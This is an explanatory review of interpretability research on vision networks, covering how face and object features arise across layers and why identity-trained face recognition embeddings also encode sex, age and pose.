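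Another rule keeps the hidden units off most of the time. *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2011), a later account of the same work, gives a target average activation of 0.003 for the first layer. Without this rule, the network failed to learn edges, so even the first stage depended on a design choice.

Lee and colleagues trained one layer at a time, fixing each layer's weights once it was trained and feeding its activations to the next. They trained the first layer on photographs of natural scenes, and its filters came to resemble short edges at various angles. For faces, they kept this layer and added two more, with 40 and 24 filters, which they trained on up to 100 face photographs from Caltech-101, a dataset of object images.

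The weights of a second-layer filter apply to edge detectors rather than pixels, so they do not form a picture. Lee and colleagues drew each filter by multiplying every first-layer edge by its weight and adding the results. They drew the third-layer filters by summing the second-layer pictures in the same way. The second-layer pictures looked like parts of faces and the third-layer ones like whole faces. Because these pictures are only weighted sums, they leave out the effect of pooling, which lets a unit respond even when an edge has moved by a pixel or two. They also do not show which photographs activate the unit most.

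The progression from small to large features was partly built into the network's design. With the filter and pooling sizes that Lee and colleagues used, a first-layer unit receives information from a square 10 pixels wide, a second-layer unit from about 39 pixels and a third-layer unit from about 120. Training determined what the filters represented at each size. Many second-layer filters trained on natural scenes responded to contours, corners and angles, while those trained only on faces represented parts of faces. Training on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes produced some parts specific to one category and others shared between categories. A network trained only on faces has little else to encode at that scale, so its eye-like filters are weak evidence that it would also learn them from a more varied collection.

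Lee and colleagues also measured how well individual features of the face-trained network separated faces from cars and motorbikes, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This is 1 if a feature's value is higher for every face than for any other image. The average was 0.39 in the first layer, 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third, so later features were more specific to faces. However, these scores do not show that the third layer depends on how the parts are arranged, because a feature that detects a single eye can tell a face from a motorbike.

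Another test by Lee and colleagues addresses the question more directly. They blacked out the left half of new face photographs and used the network's two-way weights to let the third layer influence the second. After 20 rounds of this exchange, the second layer had filled in much of the missing half, whereas it hardly responded there after a single upward pass. The third layer must therefore have encoded something about which parts go together and where, although the paper showed only selected examples and called the result a proof of concept.

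### The "face neuron"

The photographs in the 2009 experiment had no labels, but someone had chosen them because they showed faces. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, considered this selection a form of supervision and tried to do without it. They took one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. A standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 random patches from these frames.

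Their network was a nine-layer sparse autoencoder that repeated a sequence of filtering, pooling and contrast adjustment three times. It had a billion connections, compared with about 10 million in other large networks of the time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Neither the network nor the images are large by current standards, but in 2012 it was striking that a network could learn anything like a face detector from unlabelled video.

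Le and colleagues found the "face neuron" by testing every unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random objects. For each unit, they recorded the lowest and highest activation, tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between the two, and kept the threshold that best separated faces from objects. They then reported the best unit. A program that always answered "no face" would be right 64.8% of the time.

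| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit with random, untrained weights | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

The best unit thus made about half as many errors as the constant answer would, but still misclassified more than 6,700 images. Choosing both the unit and its threshold on the test images inflates the score, though probably only slightly, because the untrained network went through the same search and scored only about two points above the constant answer. Removing the training images in which a detector found faces lowered the best unit's score by nine points, which is good evidence that the unit had learned from the faces in the videos.

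The same search also found units that detected cat faces with about 75% accuracy and human bodies with about 77%. The experiment supports the last stage of the familiar account, in which a late unit responds to faces, better than the middle stage, because Le and colleagues did not look for units that detect eyes or noses, or test whether the face unit depended on them.

### Two ways to picture a unit

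Le and colleagues used two methods, both still common, to check what their best unit responded to. In the simpler one, a researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and inspects the photographs that activated it most. Le and colleagues displayed the top 48.

The other method constructs an image. The researcher starts from an arbitrary image x and uses back-propagation to calculate how the unit's activation f(x) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The weights stay fixed and the pixels change, each by a small step in the direction that raises the activation. After each step the image is rescaled to a fixed overall strength, since otherwise more contrast alone could keep raising the activation. The cycle repeats until the activation stops rising, which gives an approximate solution to

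x* = arg max f(x), subject to |x| = 1

Le and colleagues obtained a blurry face this way. They noted that the images producing the strongest responses may reflect noise, and that the optimisation can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change improves the image but a quite different image would do better.

Both methods can mislead. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two numbers: how closely the image matches a face, from 0 to 1, and 0.9 times how closely it matches a clock. If the collection contains plenty of clear faces, the 48 strongest images will all be faces, even though a perfect clock gives 0.9, more than a face in poor light. Optimisation will end at a clock if it starts from an image slightly more like a clock, and at a face from most other starting points, so a single run reveals only one of the two. Researchers can reduce the problem by repeating the optimisation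 from many starting points and by inspecting images from the whole range of activations.

According to *ESSI* (2026), one unit usually responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and the early units of the image network Inception that turned out to be neat edge filters were lucky exceptions. The images that activate a unit most strongly can also share more than the property a viewer notices first. Forty-eight photographs of faces share an oval outline, a range of colours and a central position, and the unit may respond to any of these. Telling these possibilities apart requires altered images, such as faces with the parts rearranged.

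### Face units without any training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) ran that kind of test on an untrained network in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They gave random weights to AlexNet, a convolutional network for recognising objects, and showed it grey images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other objects. At the significance level they used, chance would account for a few dozen at most. The units also responded more to faces in image sets that the researchers had not used to select them.

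These units responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects, so they were not simply detecting eyes or skin. They also responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones. They made up less than 0.05% of the units in the first two layers and about 0.5% in the next three.

Other objects had selective units too. Among the units whose preferred images Baek and colleagues reconstructed, 772 preferred horns and 465 preferred faces. In a larger test, 39 of 1,000 object categories had selective units, and categories whose images clustered more tightly in the last layer tended to have more selective units. They concluded that objects with a simple, consistent layout are likely to produce selective units by chance. Photographs of faces closely resemble one another, so a random combination of pixels that responds to one face will often respond to others.

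To picture what each unit responded to most strongly, the researchers presented 2,500 images with bright and dark blobs in random places, weighted each image by the unit's response, and added them together. They repeated this procedure 100 times. The resulting images for face units had a face-like layout. A second method searched the outputs of an image generator for those that produced the strongest responses. These images are more lifelike, but the generator had been trained on photographs, so some of the realistic detail may come from the generator rather than from the random network.

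This undermines the claim that a network must learn eyes and noses before it can have units that prefer whole faces, because the random network had no learned parts to combine. Depth still mattered, since the units were largely absent from the earliest layers. When Baek and colleagues trained the network on images that included many faces, the face units became fewer but more selective. The units became less selective after training on images with few faces or on the ordinary ImageNet collection, which contains faces but has no category for them.

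The results also seem to conflict with the experiment by Le and colleagues, in which random weights performed poorly. Part of the explanation is that "selective" is a weak term. A unit counts as selective if its response to faces is reliably higher on average, even if many individual faces produce less activity than many objects. Le and colleagues required a single threshold to separate faces from objects, in photographs not matched for size or brightness. A unit can therefore be selective for faces and still be far from a usable face detector.

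### Shape or texture?

If later layers assemble parts into wholes, they should respond to overall shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. When shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports a similar test of another network, VGG-19, whose first answer matched the shape for only five of 40 silhouettes filled with the surface of a different object.

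In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, people identified such objects by shape in 87% of trials, compared with 35% for five leading networks. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers told the people to judge by shape but could not instruct the networks to do so.

The design of the networks does not force this result. When the 2018 study retrained the same kind of network on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, the network learned to use shape. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* similarly found that convolutional networks could learn shape from simple artificial images, but tended to use colour and texture instead when those were available.

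A later reply, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), disputes the original diagnosis. It argues against making a network choose between two conflicting cues, and instead weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy falls. By this measure, the networks relied heavily on local shape (the form of small regions), and modern training methods reduced that reliance. This method is also imperfect, because weakening a cue never removes it completely.

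Both sides cast doubt on the last step of the familiar account, in which the network combines parts into a whole, but not on the earlier steps. A network that relies on local shape may well have features for ears and paws, but it need not represent how they fit together, because a few distinctive details are often enough to identify an object.

Telling people apart is a different task, since everyone has two eyes above a nose. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested two networks trained to identify faces. They either moved the features, for example by changing the distance between the eyes, or replaced the eyes or mouth with another person's. Both changes altered the networks' representations, but moving the features had a larger effect. That comparison is hard to interpret because how far to move a feature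 is an arbitrary choice, but the networks are clearly sensitive to spacing. Findings about texture in object networks therefore can't be assumed to apply to face networks.

### Does the order hold in newer networks?

Early units in a convolutional network can only detect small patterns. A vision transformer can combine information from across the whole image in its first layer, so it is a better test of whether simple features come first for some reason other than how the units are connected.

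*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) examined four vision transformers with 12 layers each. For each unit, a program collected the images that activated it most and chose the best-fitting label from a list of 20,000 words, using CLIP, a model that scores how well words match pictures. Many units in the first layer had the same simple label, and in one transformer 19 of them were labelled "green". Colours dominated at the start, textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated towards the end. A convolutional network showed much the same order. One transformer, DINOv2, differed somewhat, because the complexity of the images that most activated its units peaked in the middle layers and dipped before the end.

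Because these labels come from the strongest-images method, they share its limitation. Dorszewski and colleagues also discarded labels that fitted poorly, which left about 320 of the 768 units in each layer. The order they found runs from simple to complex, but it differs from the one in the familiar account. Their categories include colours, textures and objects but not parts, so the study cannot show whether there is a stage that represents parts such as eyes and noses.

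Other work suggests that the middle layers are the hardest to describe. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of three transformers into features, and people annotated 6,600 of them. Colours and other simple features appeared early and objects late. Many of the middle features had no simple name, such as one for the narrow space between two objects and another for vanishing points in perspective. We would expect recognisable parts there if successive layers built objects out of parts.

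Probes show a similar progression in what can be read from each layer. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), object outlines were easiest to read from a transformer's fifth layer and distance from the viewer from its eighth, and both were harder to read by the twelfth and last. The yaw of a face also became easier and then harder to read in the identity-trained network that Dhar and colleagues probed. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), the middle layers of most models best encoded which side of a contour belongs to the object. Probes on early layers had some success with ordinary photographs but fell to about chance on images designed to test specific shape cues, so they had probably relied on superficial correlations.

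The layers of a transformer are also less distinct than separate stages would be. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which transformers used information from the whole image in their early layers, and their representations changed less from layer to layer than those of convolutional networks. Connections that skip layers carry simple information forward, so a late layer can represent both an object and its colours.

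All of these transformers were trained on general images. Far less is known about the intermediate features of face recognition models, and *SCOUT* (2026) notes that few studies have examined them from the inside. *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a direct way to look for parts. The method divides photographs of two people into 784 patches each, sorts the patches into eight facial regions, and compares the codes that DINOv3, a general-purpose transformer, gives them. If codes from the same region are more similar across the two people than codes from different regions, the network encodes something like facial parts without having been trained to find them. However, noses also tend to occupy the same place in two cropped photographs, so some of the similarity could come from position. Moving or rotating one of the faces would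 help separate the two explanations.

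## Why does a network trained only to tell people apart also learn sex, age and pose?

The middle layers of face recognition models are still poorly understood, but researchers have studied the final embedding closely. A recognition system stores and compares embeddings, so anyone with access to the system can collect embeddings for thousands of labelled photographs and test what information those embeddings contain.

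### What identity-trained networks encode

In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), Liu, Luo and colleagues trained a network first to tell apart 8,000 people, using about 20 photographs of each, and then to predict attribute tags. After the identity stage alone, units in a late hidden layer responded to race, sex and age. Leaving out the identity stage made the final attribute predictions worse, which was early evidence that learning identities helps with attributes. The paper's final accuracy figures are less useful here because by then the network had also learned from attribute tags.

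*Beyond Identity* tested embeddings without any such second stage. The researchers fitted a classifier to predict many attributes at once from the embeddings of two widely used networks, FaceNet (128 numbers per face) and ArcFace (512), and tested it on people it had not seen. The classifier had hidden layers, so its scores show what information is present in the embedding rather than what a linear probe could read. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on photographs tagged with an attribute and the accuracy on those without the tag, so guessing gives 50% however rare the tag is.

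| CelebA tag | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Wearing hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Blond hair | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Mouth slightly open | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

The researchers studied 113 attributes in two datasets and classed 39 as easily predictable, meaning balanced accuracy was above 90%. Another 35 passed 90% only on the half of the photographs where the classifier was most confident, and the remaining 39 did not pass even then. Beards, glasses, hats and hair colour were mostly easier to predict than the shape of the face, nose or mouth. This surprised the researchers, since a recognition network should rely on permanent features and ignore changeable ones.

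Some of the differences in this ranking come from the tags, not the embedding. Human annotators agree little better than chance on which faces are oval, so no classifier could predict that tag well, however much the embedding contained about face shape. Other scores may overstate what the embedding contains about a feature. Few men in CelebA wear lipstick, for example. If half the photographs showed women, 80% of the women wore lipstick and none of the men did, a classifier using only sex could answer "lipstick" for every woman and be right about all the wearers and about 83% of everyone else. Its balanced accuracy would be 92%, without any information about lips.

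The count of 39 also depends heavily on FaceNet. In the second dataset, the tag "Asian" counts as easily predictable because FaceNet's embeddings gave 95.5%, although ArcFace's gave only 66.2%.

Pose, lighting and identity all vary at once in ordinary photographs, which makes it hard to see how an embedding organises them. So in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) rendered 140 laser-scanned heads, 70 male and 70 female, at five viewpoints from frontal to 60 degrees, under two kinds of lighting. They ran the 1,400 images through a network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. The study came from the group of Alice O'Toole, who had worked on sex and identity in autoassociators in the 1990s.

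Linear probes on the embeddings classified sex correctly in 98.2% of the images and lighting in 95.2%, and estimated viewpoint with an average error of 6.3 degrees. Always guessing 30 degrees would give an average error of 17 degrees. Hill and colleagues fitted each probe on some heads and tested it on others, so the probes could not succeed by memorising people, as EMPATH's sex classifier could have. With a smaller network, trained on 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, accuracy was 91.0% for sex and 97.4% for lighting, and the average viewpoint error was 7.3 degrees.

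A two-dimensional map of the embeddings showed groups nested within groups. Men and women occupied roughly separate regions, and each person's images formed a cluster within one of them. Within each cluster, the images were grouped by lighting, and within each lighting group they were ordered by viewpoint. Reducing 512 dimensions to two distorts distances, so the map shows which images are neighbours more reliably than how far apart the groups are.

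### What the training loss rewards

The loss is the number that training reduces. During training, a recognition network usually has an extra layer on top of the embedding h, with one output for each person in the training set. Output j has its own weights wⱼ and constant bⱼ, and it computes the total wⱼ · h + bⱼ. The softmax function turns these totals into probabilities that add up to 1. For a photograph of person y, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y:

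L = −ln [ exp(w_y · h + b_y) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ) ]

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives ln 2, or about 0.69. Engineers usually discard the extra layer after training and keep the embedding, which also works for people who were not in the training set.

Many newer networks use a stricter version. ArcFace considers only the angle θⱼ between the embedding and each person's weights, and adds a margin m to the angle for the right person:

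L = −ln [ exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θⱼ) ) ]

The sum runs over everyone except y. The constant s is often 64, and the margin is usually 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees. Suppose an embedding lies 60 degrees from the right person and 80 degrees from the only competitor. Without the margin, the loss is almost zero. With the margin, the 60 degrees count as 88.6, so the competitor appears closer and the loss is about 9.6. Training therefore keeps pulling the embeddings of a person's photographs together after the network has begun to name that person correctly. Liu and colleagues used a simpler method for the same purpose. They added a term to the softmax loss consisting of the squared distances between the feature vectors for photographs of the same person.

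Neither formula contains a term for sex, age or pose, but information about some attributes can still lower the loss. Hill and colleagues' smaller network was trained on faces of 10,575 people. If we assume for simplicity that all are equally likely, a network with no information about a face gives each person a probability of 1/10,575, and its loss is ln 10,575 = 9.27.

Suppose half of these people are male and the network can tell a person's sex from any photograph. It can then rule out half of the candidates and spread its probability over the rest, which lowers the loss by ln 2, to 8.57. But if everyone smiles in half of their photographs, detecting a smile leaves all 10,575 people equally likely, and the loss stays at 9.27.

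In general, the most that an attribute a can lower the loss on its own is

H(a) − H(a | person)

This is the mutual information between the attribute and the person's identity. H(a) is the uncertainty about the attribute over all photographs, and H(a | person) is the uncertainty that remains once the person is known. H(a | person) is zero for an attribute that never changes within a person, and it equals H(a) for an attribute that varies in the same way for everyone.

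Habits such as smiling fall in between. If half the people smile in 80% of their photographs and the other half in 20%, H(a) is 0.69 and H(a | person) is 0.50, so seeing whether someone is smiling lowers the loss by 0.19. This helps explain the surprising result in *Beyond Identity*. Glasses, beards and hair colour can change, but many people keep them for years, so they help a network tell one person's photographs from another's.

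The arithmetic shows that learning sex can be useful, but not that it is necessary. Information about sex lowers the loss by ln 2 only when the network can't yet identify the person. Once the network identifies the person with certainty, the loss is zero and sex can't lower it further. Fourteen independent, evenly split attributes would be enough to distinguish all 10,575 people, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and sex need not be one of them.

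Leroy and colleagues make the same point about the geometry of the embedding space. The loss requires different people to be far apart but doesn't otherwise constrain how they are arranged. For example, two men and two women could sit at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the sexes if the men share a side, but not if they are at opposite corners. Swapping a man and a woman, along with their output weights, can turn one arrangement into the other without changing the average loss.

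Leroy and colleagues made their argument about the triplet loss, which compares photographs three at a time, but it also applies to the softmax loss. They attribute the separation of men and women in real models to the combined effect of the starting weights, optimisation method, architecture and data.

The data and the architecture probably explain most of why the network learns these attributes. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activation vectors, even before training, and two men's faces are on average more alike than a man's and a woman's. Scattering men's faces among women's would mean moving similar faces apart and dissimilar ones together, without reducing the loss. Shared features also let the network tell many people apart with fewer units. A hidden unit that responds to a heavy brow helps distinguish thousands of people from thousands of others, whereas one that responds to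 a particular person's scar helps identify only that person.

### Broad distinctions first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives a reason to expect a network to learn broad distinctions such as sex early in training. The paper presents an exact solution for how a very simple network learns. The network has one hidden layer and linear units, so its output is W₂W₁x. The input x identifies an item, such as a canary or an oak, and the network learns to output the item's properties, such as flying or having bark.

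What the network learns depends on a table Σ of how strongly each item goes with each property. Singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, splits the table into separate patterns, called modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v describes a distinction between items, such as animals versus plants, and the matching u lists the properties that go with it. The number s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. It is larger for animals versus plants than for birds versus fish, because the broader distinction involves more items. If every mode starts at a tiny strength ε, a mode comes within ε of its final strength after a time

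t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate. With ε = 0.01, a mode with s = 3 takes 1.9τ and a mode with s = 1 takes 4.6τ. When the stronger mode is complete, the weaker one has reached only about 31% of its final strength. A network without a hidden layer learns all its modes at the same relative pace, so the order is a result of depth. In an earlier simulation with nonlinear units, a network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

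The solution assumes linear units, small random starting weights, a low learning rate and nearly uncorrelated inputs. The last assumption fits faces badly, because photographs of faces are highly correlated. In the example Saxe and colleagues use, the structure is in the outputs, since canaries and salmon share the property of moving. In face recognition the outputs are names, which have nothing in common, so the structure is in the photographs.

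The same equations still suggest that a network would learn broad distinctions first. If a linear network learns names from photographs, each row of Σ is one person's average photograph multiplied by a constant. Smiles and head turns largely average out if everyone's photographs vary in a similar way, leaving the average face and the differences between people. The strongest modes describe differences that change many pixels consistently. Sex is one such difference, which is why O'Toole's group found it among the large components of face photographs. While the weights are still small, Σ alone determines how fast each mode grows, so the network would learn sex before finer details. Applying this to face networks is an extrapolation, because they are nonlinear and often start from weights trained on other images.

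### Do lasting attributes shape the embedding more?

If embeddings reflect what helps to identify people, attributes that stay the same across a person's photographs should most influence how people are arranged. Leroy and colleagues tested this in five models, using about 30 photographs of each of 1,965 people from CelebA and the dataset's 40 attribute tags.

For each attribute, the researchers sampled at most one photograph per person for each value of the tag. They then compared distances between embeddings with the same tag to distances between embeddings with different tags. If the attribute had no influence on how the embeddings were arranged, the two sets of distances would have the same distribution. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of same-sex pairs and 35% of mixed-sex pairs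 are closer than a certain distance, the gap at that distance is 0.25.

The distributions differed significantly for a large majority of the attributes. But all the statistics were well below 1, so no attribute divides the space into distinct clusters as identity does.

Leroy and colleagues then calculated how much each tag varies across one person's photographs, averaged over people. This average is H(a | person) in the loss arithmetic. It was low for "Male" and "Bald" and high for "Smiling" and "Mouth Slightly Open". In all five models, the tags that varied least within a person tended to influence the distances most. The table gives each model's rank correlation and its average distances between photographs of the same person and of different people in another dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

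| Model | Correlation | Distance, same person | Distance, different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (ResNet50) | −0.566 | 0.290 | 0.996 |
| SphereFaceR | −0.606 | 0.276 | 0.993 |
| ArcFace (ResNet18) | −0.619 | 0.327 | 0.994 |
| FaceNet | −0.626 | 0.670 | 1.376 |
| AdaFace | −0.656 | 0.370 | 0.995 |

FaceNet's distances are ordinary straight-line distances, and the others are 1 minus the cosine similarity.

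The correlations are fairly strong and consistent, and they agree with the loss arithmetic, but errors in the tags could produce some of the same pattern. When annotators disagree about whether a face is oval, the tag changes between photographs of the same person even though the face doesn't. This raises the measured variation within the person and weakens any link between the tag and the embedding. Many of the 40 tags, including those for beards, lipstick and makeup, are also related to sex, so the tags are not independent evidence.

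Variation within a person is also only one of the formula's two terms. If 2% of people are bald and always stay bald, H(a | person) is zero but H(a) is only 0.10, so baldness would lower the loss by less, on average, than the smiling habit in the earlier example. A fuller test would correlate the distances with H(a) minus H(a | person).

### Attribute information falls during training

Dhar and colleagues followed attributes through the layers of two identity-trained networks and through the course of training. They used a measure called expressivity, which estimates the mutual information between activation vectors and an attribute. A second network, T, receives an activation vector f and an attribute value, and outputs a number. Training adjusts T to maximise

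V = average of T(f, a) − ln(average of exp T(f, ã))

The first average pairs each vector with the attribute value of its own photograph, while the second uses values ã shuffled among the photographs. If the vectors contain no information about the attribute, shuffling makes no difference and V cannot rise above zero, apart from chance patterns in a limited sample. If they do, T can learn to give higher numbers to the true pairs. The highest V that T could reach is a lower bound on the mutual information. Dhar and colleagues averaged 16 runs for each estimate, using images of 3,531 people. The sex and age values, like those for yaw, were another network's estimates.

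In one of the networks, the expressivity of yaw was 1.36 and 1.48 at two intermediate layers, 1.23 at the pooling layer and 0.59 at the embedding. The expressivity of identity, by contrast, was low in the early layers and rose steeply at the end. In the embeddings of both networks, age had the highest expressivity, followed by sex and then yaw.

The expressivity of all three attributes peaked early in training, within 25,000 steps in one network and 40,000 in the other. It then fell quickly for yaw and slightly for sex and age. In the first network, the expressivity of yaw dropped from 1.13 at 25,000 steps to 0.68 at 100,000 and 0.59 at 200,000, while the error of a linear probe rose from 9.4 to 11.7 degrees over the same period. The trend for age is much less clear. The expressivity of age was 1.22 at 50,000 steps, 1.39 at 100,000 and 1.19 at 200,000, and the probe's error stayed at about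 eight years.

Researchers often say that attributes "emerge" in identity-trained networks. This describes the early part of training, when the network learns features that divide people into broad groups and attributes become easier to read. The decline comes later, as the network gets better at telling individuals apart and loses some of the information that doesn't help with that, especially about yaw. The finished embedding has less information about yaw than it had at the peak, but still enough for a probe to estimate it roughly.

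The evidence for the early rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall. Dhar and colleagues started from networks trained to recognise objects, not from random weights. At step zero they also had to use a different layer instead of the embedding. In the first network, that layer had 2,048 numbers and the embedding had 512. Some of the initial change could therefore come from comparing different layers.

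Expressivity and linear probes also sometimes give different results. Between the pooling layer and the embedding, the expressivity of yaw halves, but the linear probe's error barely rises, from 11.57 to 11.65 degrees. The last layer may remove information that only a nonlinear probe could recover, or the expressivity estimator may perform differently on vectors of different lengths.

Comparing attributes with each other is even harder. Age can take more values than sex, so there is more uncertainty to remove. Most of each person's images in the test set also came from a short period, so age partly identified the person. Such an attribute is as useful for reducing the loss as a permanent one. Dhar and colleagues concluded that age matters most for recognition, followed by sex and then yaw, but they based this ranking on expressivity, which measures only what a layer contains, not what the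 network uses.

*AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured expressivity in three networks that recognise people by their bodies, and found a similar decline for yaw. The expressivity of yaw peaked in the middle layers and fell during training. By contrast, the expressivity of body mass index, which stays roughly constant for a person over a short period, rose in one network from about 0.6 in the early layers to over 1.2 in the last.

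Sex is also constant for each person, yet its expressivity in the final layer was lower than that of pitch, the up-and-down tilt of the head, in all three networks. In one of them, it dropped early in training and settled at about 0.13. Comparing sex with continuous attributes is unfair because the expressivity of an evenly split label can reach at most 0.69, but 0.13 is low even against that limit. An attribute that is constant for each person therefore need not be strongly encoded, since a network can tell people apart in other ways.

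### Why does pose survive?

If everyone's photographs show the same range of head angles, representing pose does not lower the identity loss. A margin loss also pulls the network's representations of a person's photographs together, whatever the pose. The network still represents pose partly because this pull becomes extremely weak before those representations become identical.

In the larger ArcFace model that Leroy and colleagues tested, the average distance between photographs of the same person is 0.29, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Photographs of different people are almost at right angles. The same-person distance would result if each photograph lay about 33 degrees from its person's central direction. If the other 10,574 people were all at right angles to such a photograph, the ArcFace loss would be less than a billionth, even with the margin, so training would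 gain practically nothing by removing the remaining differences between photographs of the same person. It would gain more if another person lay only 60 degrees away, where the loss would be about 1.8. Despite the scatter, the model judges 99.9% of LFW pairs correctly.

A linear probe can detect a small difference as long as it is consistent. Suppose people differ by 10 units along one direction of the embedding, and turning the head shifts the embedding by 0.1 units along another direction that nothing else affects. Pose would then account for about one ten-thousandth of the variance, but a probe with a large enough weight on that direction could predict it perfectly. So an accurate probe for pose is not evidence that pose makes up much of the embedding.

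Hill and colleagues showed this difference in scale with caricatures, making each head more or less distinctive by moving it away from or towards the average head. At full distinctiveness, two images of the same person almost always had more similar embeddings than images of two different people of the same sex. At 25% distinctiveness, this was true only 73.5% of the time, and many images clustered by viewpoint, lighting and sex instead of by person. Viewpoint had also affected the embeddings at full distinctiveness, but the larger differences between people had masked its effect.

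The network may also be unable to remove information about pose completely. A profile view hides one eye and much of the mouth, so the network has to recognise the person from different evidence, and some people are harder to tell apart from that angle. Real training photographs also do not show everyone in the same range of poses. If some people appear mostly in posed portraits and others mostly on stage, head angle provides a little information about identity, just as a habitual smile does.

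In another experiment, Leroy and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a synthetic face in small steps, and recorded which way the embedding moved. They then compared this direction with the directions for nearby embeddings of the same synthetic person. Their measure was 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are on average at right angles. In FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, head angle and age had the lowest values, and contrast and illumination had the highest. Turning the head moves nearby embeddings in relatively similar directions, which makes pose easier to decode with a linear probe.

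The directions must also be fairly similar from person to person, because the viewpoint probe fitted by Hill and colleagues worked on heads that were not used to fit it. When Leroy and colleagues trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on faces that varied only in head angle, the movements for head angle became less orderly, as expected if the models were learning to ignore it. Their measure uses only the direction of each movement, not its size, so it cannot show how much turning the head affects whether two photographs match.

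## Does a single unit stand for an attribute, or do many units together?

A linear probe recovers sex or pose from a weighted sum of all the numbers in an embedding, so a good score doesn't show whether one unit carries nearly all the information or hundreds of units carry a little each. If one unit carries nearly all of it, a researcher could find the "sex unit", inspect it and perhaps switch it off. If the information is spread across many units, single units would look as uninformative as EMPATH's noise-like holons, and only combinations of units could be interpreted. Researchers have reported evidence for both arrangements in identity-trained networks.

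### Single units that track an attribute

In *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) trained DeepID2+, a network with four convolutional layers, on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people. Its top hidden layer has 512 units. On average, a photograph activated 292 of them, and a typical unit was active for a little over half of the photographs. When the researchers replaced each activation with "on" or "off", the network's accuracy at matching faces fell only from 98.70% to 97.67%, so most of the information about identity was in which units were active rather than in how active they were.

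For each of a range of attributes, the researchers then looked for the single unit that best separated photographs with the attribute from those without it. They used photographs of people the network had not seen in training and measured balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%. The best single units reached about 97% for some attributes and for some individual people. Units were strongly selective for male, white, Black, Asian, child, senior, bald and grey-haired faces, and less so for youth, middle age and other hair colours. Some units indicated an attribute by being inactive when it was present.

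Part of this selectivity may be for particular people. The test photographs came from LFW, which has many pictures of a few public figures, such as George W. Bush and Colin Powell. A unit that responded only to Powell would appear partly selective for Black faces. Sun and colleagues mention only that they split the photographs randomly for fitting and testing, so the same person could appear in both sets. This explanation is less likely for selectivity for sex, because no one person accounts for a large share of the photographs of men or women.

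Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, searched every convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on identities. They ranked each layer's units by how much each unit contributed to predicting each of CelebA's 40 tags, then fitted a classifier to one unit at a time. The table compares the best unit with the best whole layer, and with the same network after further training on the tags.

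| CelebA tag | Best unit | Best layer | Network trained on tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Wearing hat | 96.3% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 96.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Smiling | 83.4% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Big nose | 68.7% | 72.6% | 83.9% |
| Wearing necklace | 54.7% | 62.7% | 86.2% |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4% | 83.1% | 90.2% |

The scores for hats and glasses are less impressive than they look, because most people in celebrity photographs wear neither. Diniz and Schwartz do not report what proportion of their test photographs show either one. If 5% showed a hat, a program that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time, 1.3 percentage points below the best unit's accuracy.

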